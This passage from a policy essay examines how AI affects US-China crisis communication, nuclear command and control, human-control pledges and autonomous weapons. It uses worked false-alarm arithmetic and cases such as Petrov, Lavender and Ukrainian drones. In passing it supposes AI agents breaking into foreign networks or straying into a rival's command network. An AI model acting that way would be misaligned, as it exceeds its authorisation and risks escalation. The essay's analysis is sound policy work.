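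The two armed forces are working on crisis communication through a separate channel. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on it as soon as possible, and their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), mentions avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither mentions AI. Церковный's Russian magazine article *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026) summarises a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration had slowed the memorandum. The reef collision could therefore be covered by neither the civilian channel, which is for advanced models,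 nor the military one, which does not deal with AI. Adding a line about AI to the memorandum could fix this.

### What if the warning is false, or never comes?

A state could attack and then call it an accident to gain time. Suppose an admiral whose ship has come under fire thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that rivals send an "accident" message after 90 per cent of accidents and 60 per cent of deliberate attacks. In 100 such cases, 45 messages would be true and 30 false, so a message should raise the admiral's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent.

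The message is much more credible if it contains something an attacker would not want to give away, such as the boat's exact position and permission to disable it. If only 10 per cent of attackers were willing to send that, while honest states sent it as often as before, 45 of 50 messages would be true, and the admiral could be 90 per cent sure that his was one of them. A notice should give the recipient time to check it, so that he doesn't have to take it on trust. The admiral can still move his ship out of range while he checks.

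Silence is probably a bigger problem than lying. On 9 March 2022 an Indian crew accidentally fired a cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan without killing anyone. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not warned it. India admitted the accident two days later, after Pakistan had made it public. The countries' agreement on missile tests covered only ballistic missiles, so India had no specific duty to give notice. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986 until instruments in Sweden picked up the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

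Both governments kept quiet about something their neighbours were bound to discover, and both looked worse for it. Leaders who remember this have a reason to report a drone that fires on a foreign ship. They have much less reason to report an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network, because the victim may never find it or may blame someone else, and reporting it could expose a secret operation. The channel will therefore probably work best for incidents at sea and worst for those in cyberspace. Governments may also be more willing to report a company's model than one run by their own intelligence services.

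The remaining worry is that a channel may reassure leaders without making them safer. Asia Society warns that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless the agencies that understand AI gain more authority. Leaders might also approve riskier deployments because they expect to use the channel to explain any accident. This is the Chinese seat-belt argument again, and it applies to both countries. An admiral deciding whether a boat may fire while out of contact should assume there is no hotline, since no message would arrive in time to stop it.

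Testing a hotline would show how far leaders can rely on it. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposes adding AI-caused emergencies to the crisis protocols and exercises of the United States and China. The two governments could start by sending unannounced test messages at night and on public holidays, and giving both leaders a record of how long each reply took.

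## What would human control of nuclear weapons have to cover?

Biden and Xi promised in Lima that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a leader who has only minutes to decide must rely on assessments that officers and machines have already produced. Human control therefore also depends on nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. The United States and China could use AI in almost every part of this system without breaking the Lima pledge.

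### From the sensor to the launch order

Suppose a rival fires long-range missiles at American silos. The missiles take about half an hour to arrive. Satellites soon detect the heat of their engines, and computers estimate where they are going. Ground radars pick them up several minutes later. Officers at a warning centre compare the two reports, look for signs of a fault, and tell the president how confident they are. The president hears a short list of options that planners wrote in advance, chooses one, and proves his identity with a code. Staff send a coded order to the crews, who check it and launch. All this may leave the president less than ten minutes to think, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

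In some crises, leaders might instead have days or weeks, as Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

The United States has also made a broader pledge than the one from Lima. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The table compares the two pledges.

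| Step | What AI could do | Does the Lima pledge cover it? | Does the 2022 US pledge cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, long before a crisis | Propose targets and flight paths | No | Unclear |
| Early warning | Recognise missile engines in satellite data | No | Probably |
| Combining data | Turn satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one verdict | No | Probably |
| Prediction | Estimate whether a rival is about to strike | No | Unclear, since intelligence staff may do this outside the nuclear system |
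| Options | Rank the possible responses and recommend one | No | Probably |
| Decision | Choose whether to strike | Yes | Yes |
| Communications | Route the order and check that it is genuine | No | Yes |
| Launch and targeting | Reassign missiles if some fail | Unclear | Yes |

The American pledge still does not explain what the human must do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre of CNAS ask whether an officer could comply just by passing an algorithm's recommendation to the president, without examining the data. They also show how much a label can matter, using the example of software that detects a missile being fuelled and might report either "fueling" or "preparing to launch". An analyst will probably look for more evidence after reading "fueling" than after reading "preparing to launch", which sounds like a finished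 conclusion.

### How likely is an alarm to be real?

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched several long-range missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether this was an attack. According to Depp and Scharre, he suspected a malfunction because the number of missiles was oddly low and the warning radars had not picked them up. He correctly reported a false alarm.

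Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have had the same doubts, so nobody can know whether he prevented a war. But he did use knowledge that was not in the satellite data, that a country starting a nuclear war was unlikely to begin with a handful of missiles.

Simple arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt such an alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm a decade. Over 100,000 years, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms, or about 1 per cent, would be real.

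If AI cut false alarms tenfold, to one a century, 99 of the 1,099 alarms in the same period would be real, or about 9 per cent. That would be a great improvement, but about ten in eleven alarms would still be false. An alarm would be as likely to be real as false only if false alarms occurred about once in 1,000 years, and no government could wait long enough to confirm that rate. Detecting more of the real attacks would make almost no difference, because even a perfect detector would add just one real alarm.

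The improved system could be more dangerous than the old one. Suppose officers using the old system recognise 99 of every 100 false alarms and wrongly pass one on to the president about every 1,000 years. The new system produces a tenth as many false alarms, but if officers come to trust it and recognise only 80 in 100, they will pass one on about every 500 years. The new system is safer only if they miss fewer than one false alarm in ten. They would also get very little practice at recognising false alarms, since most would never see one in their careers.

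These figures change in a crisis. If the chance of an attack during one tense month is 1 in 100, and the old system gives false alarms at its usual rate, an alarm that month has about a 54 per cent chance of being real. But a crisis can also cause more false alarms, because the rival's forces are more active. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the figure would fall to about 11 per cent. The most important number is how likely the rival was to attack before the alarm, and the warning system cannot measure it. Estimating it remains a political judgement, and advisers who know the rival should take part.

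A second, independent sensor can help more than a better version of the first. The United States requires two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm an attack. In the original example, suppose radars confirm 99 per cent of real alarms but only 1 in 1,000 false ones. An alarm from both sensors is then real about 91 per cent of the time. But if a single fault fools both in 1 per cent of false alarms, that figure falls to about 47 per cent.

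In November 1979, a training tape ended up in an American warning computer and produced the signs of a Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains all the signals that a real attack would produce. That is true if the AI gets its data from the computer running the tape. An AI with its own connection to the sensors might have detected that they showed no missiles. Depp and Scharre suggest using two AI systems with different algorithms and training data, but both would have made the same mistake unless they also had separate inputs.

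### Why "a human in the loop" is too little

Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, imagines a command chain in which the leader is the only person. Software processes the satellite and radar data and produces a confident recommendation for the leader to accept or reject. This would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, but the leader would know only what the software had reported. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, would make it even harder to reject the recommendation.

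Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control". He admits they have no firm definition, but thinks they at least make governments consider what the person is there to do. A practical test would be whether someone in the chain has a separate source of information, enough time to consult it, and the authority to stop the process. Petrov passed most of this test, but the leader in Lin's example fails it.

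Shanahan is more worried about AI outside the nuclear system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them. Image-recognition software might mistake fuel trucks for missile launchers. A language model could then include the launchers in a summary, and another program could raise its estimate of the risk of war because of that summary. The president may then hear that three sources agree, when all three rest on the same mistake, and perhaps nobody in the room will know that AI was involved.

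Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, software that produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. But analysts will soon use such tools for nearly everything, so this rule could produce so many disclosures that leaders ignore them. It would be more useful to mark only the AI-generated claims that would change the advice if they were wrong. Staff should do this before a crisis, because Shanahan is surely right that there may be no time for it during one.

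Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, think that promises of human control can create an illusion of safety. They suggest borrowing a method from nuclear power regulation. Since 1986, US regulators have had a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation. Engineers estimate how often each fault occurs and how often each safeguard fails, then multiply the figures. Saltini and Pan suggest that nuclear-armed states could keep the risk of an accidental launch below, for example, 1 in 10 million a year, whether or not AI is involved.

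Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI produces false data about an attack once a decade. Backup systems miss the error 1 time in 100, officers miss it 1 time in 100, and a leader who receives the false warning orders a strike 1 time in 10. The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in a million, which is ten times the proposed limit. If officers trust the backup systems so much that they miss half of the errors that get through, the risk rises to 1 in 20,000, or 500 times the limit. Both systems would satisfy a pledge to keep a human in the loop, although the risk in the second is 50 times as high.

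Nobody knows the real numbers. Eighty years without an accidental nuclear launch show only that the yearly risk was probably below about 4 per cent, which is far higher than 1 in 10 million. The estimate would depend heavily on how a frightened leader behaves, which can't be measured in a laboratory. Saltini and Pan accept that their method handles human and organisational failures poorly and that a confident estimate may be impossible. Even if a government doesn't believe the final figure, it can use the method to find out which safeguard matters most, or which two would fail together, but it should not tell the public that its system has met the limit.

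### What have nuclear-armed states promised?

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. The table shows each nuclear-armed state's vote and public position.

| State | Public position on human control | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for all critical actions (2022), and human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Against |
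| United Kingdom | "Human political control" at all times, regardless of any use of AI (2022) | Against |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions (2022) | Against |
| China | Human control, "instead of AI", over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Abstained |
| Russia | No widely reported pledge on AI, though its doctrine reserves the decision to the president | Against |
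| India | No widely reported pledge on AI, though a council led by the prime minister authorises use | Abstained |
| Pakistan | No widely reported pledge on AI, though a body led by the prime minister controls the arsenal | Abstained |
| North Korea | No widely reported pledge on AI, and a 2022 law that provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command | Against |
| Israel | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | Against |

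The French wording comes from a paper that France, Britain and the United States submitted to a nuclear treaty conference in 2022. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. He also found that the US State Department had put similar wording in a draft of its declaration on military AI but removed it before publication. Britain's promise of "political control" plainly requires a politician to take the decision, but it could allow software to do all the work that leads up to it.

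American policy may also have changed since Biden left office. In March 2025, under Trump, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Shanahan quotes this as a good example of a public assurance. But in the same statement Cotton said his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Faster decisions could leave people less time to notice an error.

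Under US law, the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. In 2023 members of both parties proposed a ban on funding any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control", but Congress did not pass the bill. The defence act for 2025 contains a weaker policy statement, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Depp and Scharre favour a binding law, because a later administration could not drop it without Congress. They cite a precedent from the 1980s, when Congress required an "affirmative human decision" before strategic missile defences could fire.

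Russia's Perimeter is the best-known semi-automatic system. The Soviet Union built it in the 1980s in case an American strike killed its leaders. According to Depp and Scharre, who rely on public reports, someone has to activate it first. If its sensors then indicate a nuclear attack, it waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If no signal comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and gives launch authority to a fairly junior officer on duty. Russian officials described it as ready for use in 2011, and seven years later they said they had upgraded it.

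A human therefore remains in Perimeter's loop, but that person may be a junior officer in a bunker, acting on a machine's report that Moscow has been destroyed. The designers sensibly wanted Soviet leaders to be certain of retaliation, so that they would not have to launch on the first doubtful warning. Britain deals with the same problem by having each prime minister write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government is destroyed, rather than relying on sensors to pass on authority.

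North Korea's nuclear law may describe a standing order to officers rather than an automated system. Either way, an attack meant to kill the country's leaders could lead to nuclear use without a new decision from them. Outsiders know too little about the command systems of North Korea, India, Pakistan and Israel to judge how much of each is automated.

Human control would also have to cover custody of the weapons. A crew fires a missile after a decision to attack, but a state could send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol before making that decision. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in principle be used this way. Depp and Scharre recall that the United States lost contact with a stealth drone over Afghanistan in 2011 and that Iran ended up with it. They want Washington to promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or vessels that can return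 to base. Washington would probably give up little by promising this, since senior American officers have already said they want a crew on any bomber carrying nuclear weapons.

### The UN vote and the 2026 treaty conference

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico, calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, not just of the decision to use the weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they will ensure this. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but such resolutions are not binding. At the committee stage, six nuclear-armed states voted against it, joined only by Argentina and Burundi, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

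Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarise the objections to the resolution. The United States, Britain and France complained that it left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command systems. Russia said that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan thought the resolution ignored other nuclear dangers from AI and the differences between countries' command systems. The Western complaint is accurate, since the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament. But the resolution does not ban AI from command systems, and voting against it made the three countries' own promises look less firm.

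The same argument continued in New York in April and May 2026, at a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An early draft of the final document called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reported during the talks that many states supported this and several wanted more text on AI and on the decision to use the weapons. A later draft added language on reducing the risks from AI. According to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go*, the third revision replaced all of this with a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies".

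Sethi and Samudra (2026) report in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that Russia called the wording on human control unnecessary. They infer that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. This is possible, but they describe only Russia's objection, and a government might also resist the wording to avoid foreign questions about its command system.

The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended on 22 May without adopting a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute this mainly to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. Settling that dispute would not have produced a commitment on AI, because the final draft contained none. At a meeting on 4 December that no nuclear power attended, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human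 control over them, according to a Mexican newspaper report, Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

### Where could AI make nuclear forces safer?

AI could still have a place in some parts of a nuclear force. Lin considers a use less risky if mistakes have small consequences, companies already do something similar, people have time to check the result, and there is a clear right answer to check it against. It also helps if the rest of the system can work without the AI and if someone can limit the damage when it fails.

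Using software to predict when a missile part will wear out is fairly safe by these standards. If the software is wrong, a technician replaces a good part or finds a broken one. Planning a cruise missile's route in peacetime is also fairly safe, because officers can spend weeks checking it. Choosing targets during an attack is much riskier. So is estimating a rival's intentions, since there may be no way to check the estimate until it is too late.

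AI could also strengthen human control. The United States continuously checks people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as debt, drug use or security violations. Lin suggests that AI could sort this information and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help recognise people at the entrance to a weapons site, such as by the way they walk. However, flagging staff has the same weakness as missile warning. If very few staff are dangerous, most of those flagged will be innocent, so a flag should lead to an interview rather than a dismissal.

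Early warning is the hardest case. Depp and Scharre argue that better detection would make a surprise attack less likely to succeed and so strengthen deterrence. Lin adds that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster. If Petrov's system had detected its own error, he would not have had to guess. The safest way to get this benefit is to let AI raise doubts about an alarm but not confirm one. Officers can check the reasons for a doubt, but they are tempted to stop checking when a program confirms an attack. Software could also wrongly cast doubt on a real attack, and that risk is acceptable only if the country's forces can survive the attack and retaliate later.

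### How could leaders get more time?

*The Age of AI* asks rivals to agree on a pace that leaves time to think, but a state can gain the most time by changing its own plans. Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires its missiles after sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands, so that the attack cannot destroy them. Lin points out that a country without missiles in fixed silos would have less reason to do this. He does not say whether the United States should scrap its silos. A president could instead keep them and plan to retaliate only after a confirmed nuclear explosion, using submarines and whatever else survived.

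Defenders of silos reply that an enemy would need hundreds of warheads to destroy them. Without silos, it could concentrate on a few bases and on finding submarines, and AI may make submarines easier to find. They also fear that a rival would be more tempted to strike missiles if it knew they would stay in the ground. This second objection is fairly weak for a country with submarines hidden at sea, because the attacker would still face devastating retaliation. It is stronger for a country that keeps most of its weapons on land. China nevertheless kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles for decades, although the Pentagon says it is now building the ability to launch on warning.

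A president could avoid much of the objection by privately deciding not to launch on warning. A rival could not count on that decision, so deterrence would lose little. But a secret decision would not reassure the rival, which might keep its own missiles ready to fire. Removing warheads from missiles would be more reassuring because others could verify it. In a crisis, though, both sides might hurry to put them back, and the one that finished first might be tempted to attack.

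Rivals could also agree in advance that if either leader asked for a pause, both would stop certain military actions for perhaps 12 hours. But an aggressor could use the pause to prepare, or ask for it just when the other side was about to move its weapons to safety. In the earlier example of a collision near a reef, B's generals want to disperse their missiles because A has jammed a radar, so they would not agree to leave them at known bases. A better pause would end the jamming and forbid new attacks, but let each side move weapons out of danger after telling the other. Leaders would have to use it early, because it would not help once missiles were in the air.

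A promise not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command systems would remove one reason for leaders to hurry, the fear of losing contact with their forces. Early drafts at the NPT conference mentioned interference in command and control, but the final draft did not, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

Military planners have several objections to this promise. They may want to stop a small nuclear power's missiles before launch, and intelligence agencies want to watch a rival's networks for signs of an attack. Nobody could verify the promise, because spying on a network looks much like preparing to sabotage it. Many satellites and networks also serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a broad promise would put useful targets off limits in a conventional war. Lin describes the opposite danger, in which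 an AI system authorized to attack satellites in a conventional war disables some that the enemy also needs for its nuclear forces.

A narrow promise between major nuclear powers not to attack the networks that carry missile warnings and launch orders would address some of these objections. An attacker could never be sure of disabling all of a large rival's weapons this way, so each power would lose little by giving up the attempt. Spying would probably continue despite any agreement, but leaders could still require their personal approval for any operation that enters such a network, whether a person or an AI agent carries it out.

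## How much human control do other weapons need?

A president can reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons because it may never arise. Armed forces fire other weapons thousands of times in a war, so leaders have to set a standard that lieutenants and ships' captains can apply without consulting them. Two phrases dominate the debate over that standard, "meaningful human control" and the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Both would let a warship shoot down incoming missiles automatically, but they differ on a drone that picks a new target by itself and on software that lists people to attack.

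### What do the two phrases require?

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought "meaningful human control" into the international debate in 2013, and many participants in the UN weapons talks in Geneva have used the phrase since. Supporters usually mean that a person should understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to judge each attack, should limit what it can attack, where and for how long, and should be able to stop it. Britain's defence ministry also uses it, but expects to achieve such control "through context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Britain's position is therefore closer to America's than to the campaigners'.

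The American phrase comes from the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version was the first major update since 2012, according to Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgement depends on the surroundings. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new text for keeping the old ambiguity. That criticism is fair for the phrase, but other parts of the directive are more definite.

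Both standards require operators to understand the system they are using. The directive calls for controls that trained people can readily understand, clear information about what the system is doing, and training in how it behaves when an enemy tries to defeat it. Supporters of meaningful control also want operators to know about the target, such as whether a truck is carrying shells or civilians. The directive leaves most questions about the target to the law of war, which it requires operators to obey.

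Under the directive, a weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could intend ten minutes over one field or a week over a whole strait. Supporters of meaningful control usually want tighter limits because the facts behind a decision can change before the weapon strikes. For example, a market that was empty when a drone took off may be full when it arrives.

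The standards differ most on whether a person must be able to stop the weapon. The directive incorporates a principle that the Pentagon should be able to deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. But it also allows weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input, and it requires only some of them to have a supervising operator who can intervene. Many campaigners would reject any weapon that nobody can call off. Taken literally, that rule is too strict, because it would also exclude artillery shells. The case for it is stronger with autonomous drones, which, unlike shells, may make many choices after launch.

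### Where do they give different answers?

The table applies both standards to a ship's missile defence, an attack drone and targeting software.

| System | Meaningful human control | The 2023 US directive |
|---|---|---|
| A crewed ship's defences shoot down missiles automatically while an officer watches. | Acceptable. The area is small and the officer can switch the system off. | Acceptable, without the extra senior approval that most autonomous weapons need |
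| An operator picks a truck, the drone loses its link, and it finishes the attack seconds later. | Usually acceptable, but not if someone must always be able to call it off | Acceptable. The operator chose the target, so the drone counts as semi-autonomous. |
| The same drone cannot find the truck and attacks another one. | Unacceptable, because nobody judged the second truck | Possible, but only if senior officials have approved the drone as an autonomous weapon |
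| Software lists 100 suspected fighters, and an officer approves each name. | Acceptable only if the officer has the time and information to check each one | Outside the directive, because the software is not a weapon system |

The drone can go from an easy case to a hard one without any change to its hardware. Some manufacturers and armed forces choose not to use all of a weapon's autonomy. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can perform a whole mission alone. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said an operator still had to approve each attack.

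Groups of targets are harder to classify. Under the directive, an operator may choose "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a single target, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against a formation that a reconnaissance flight found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. If so, they could easily hit a tank from another unit, or one whose crew is trying to surrender. A commander could settle this by stating in the order what the drones should do if the group breaks up.

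Even after an attack, outsiders may disagree about what happened. According to a 2021 UN report, Kargu-2 drones, made by the Turkish company STM, may have been used against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but STM disputed this.

The biggest gap in the American rules is software that draws up target lists. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data and selects targets. This would help if the definition covered only programs that nominate a particular person or object for attack, not every map and database on a military network. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to an AI agent that strays into a rival's command network.

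### Does a person's approval catch mistakes?

Requiring a person to approve each attack is useful only if that person sometimes refuses for good reasons. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to a machine's advice. In 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw ten partly hidden pictures of aircraft, each for seven or ten seconds, and had to say whether the plane belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, described as extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

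Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI system, people who knew least about AI had about a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their measure counts changes to right and wrong answers alike. Participants also identified only 2.65 of five practice pictures correctly on average, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested system. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers to AI than about how often deferring causes mistakes.

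In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a newer study, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistakes directly. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their answers with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the others did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the others 18.2 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

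The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44 to 45 per cent of trials. But it counts every unchanged answer as a rejection, so the figure appears to include many people who were already right. People probably do ignore good advice fairly often, but the reported rate is too high.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but they do not prove that military training caused the difference. Cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent of practice pictures correct compared with 52 per cent. They also had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. An officer in a targeting cell usually sees the machine's answer first, perhaps late at night with 80 more to approve, and may accept far more errors. Armed forces could also make officers record a judgement before the software shows its answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that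 people miss more errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Users therefore need more practice at spotting deliberate mistakes as the software improves.

The same problem has occurred in combat, under greater pressure. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired. In April, another battery's system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and its interceptors destroyed an American F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, made easier by an established habit of relying on the automatic settings. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the army had trained crews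 to trust the software.

Crews can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

### Lavender, Iran and Ukraine

A major dispute about human approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the report, officers mainly checked that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

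The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that officers had only seconds was probably wrong, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

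Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would help settle this, but none are public. A real check would have been feasible, since a hundred analysts could have spent half an hour on each of 37,000 names in under five working weeks. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision was the required level of confidence, which commanders chose before any analyst looked at a name. If that level is too low, even careful analysts who follow it will approve many wrong targets.

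American forces use similar software, the Maven Smart System. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in one army corps used it before 2026 to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to give commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. This helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

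These figures measure speed but not how many targets were wrong. Much of the work that 2,000 people once did was probably clerical, but some of them must have questioned doubtful targets. A defence ministry could find out whether the remaining 20 still do by planting false targets in exercises and counting how many the officers reject.

Evidence from Ukraine mostly concerns what drones do after an operator loses contact. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its course and use its own image recognition if it lost the signal. Russia had deployed the V2U drone that February. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Public accounts do not show how often either side's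 drones hit the wrong target, so it is unclear from them whether operators make fewer mistakes than software.

### When should a weapon act alone?

Strict human control over weapons can lose a battle. A supersonic missile flying just above the waves may come into view 25 kilometres from a ship and reach it in under 30 seconds. An officer who takes ten seconds to approve each of 300 drone attacks needs 50 minutes. Jamming may cut the communications link before the officer has seen anything.

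A rival may also refuse to accept the same limits, and soldiers who have to wait for permission to attack could then be killed by an enemy who does not. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June, accuses competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It gives no examples, but Russia's V2U would be one if the Ukrainian account is accurate.

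This argument is strongest for defence. A ship's captain cannot choose when a missile arrives. The system fires only at objects coming towards the ship, and an officer can switch it off. The directive similarly waives extra senior review for supervised systems that protect crewed ships and occupied bases, provided that they fire at equipment and the attack is too sudden or too large for people to handle.

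An attacker usually has more time than a defender. Ukraine planned Operation Spiderweb for about a year and a half, and its operators still chose the targets at the end. But a country facing invasion may have to strike enemy ships at sea while the enemy jams every communications link, and it could lose the war if its drones had to wait for approval. It could instead send drones that attack only large warships, inside a declared zone, for six hours. A person would then have decided what the drones may hit, where and when, though nobody could call them off.

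Automated defence is not always safe either. The Patriot batteries that destroyed two friendly aircraft were defending themselves and the troops around them, and the patrol boat in the reef example was defending itself when it fired back. Automatic fire is safest where friendly and civilian craft are absent or look very different from the threat.

Jammed links create a harder trade-off in attack. In a hypothetical example, a brigade launches 100 drones at enemy artillery, and jamming cuts off 40 before their operators can choose targets. If those 40 must abort, the brigade loses two-fifths of its attack. If they may choose their own targets and do so correctly nine times in ten, they make 36 correct attacks and 4 wrong ones. The wrong attacks might hit wrecks on an empty battlefield, but next to a village or a nuclear-armed neighbour's border, just one could do more harm than the 36 correct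 attacks do good.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that the error rate may also be higher in unfamiliar terrain, so a commander who relies on the nine-in-ten figure should know where testers measured it.

Swarms need less autonomy than the 50-minute calculation implies, because an officer can approve a group of targets, an area and a time instead of every shot. A rival's lack of restraint is a good reason to automate missile defence and to build drones that can finish an attack after losing their communications link. It is a weaker reason to let drones choose their own targets, because wrong attacks kill civilians and friendly troops whatever the enemy does. But if such drones become reliable enough to decide battles, a country that forbids them everywhere will lose more soldiers. Limits on particular missions are therefore easier to justify than a complete ban.

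### What can only a head of government decide?

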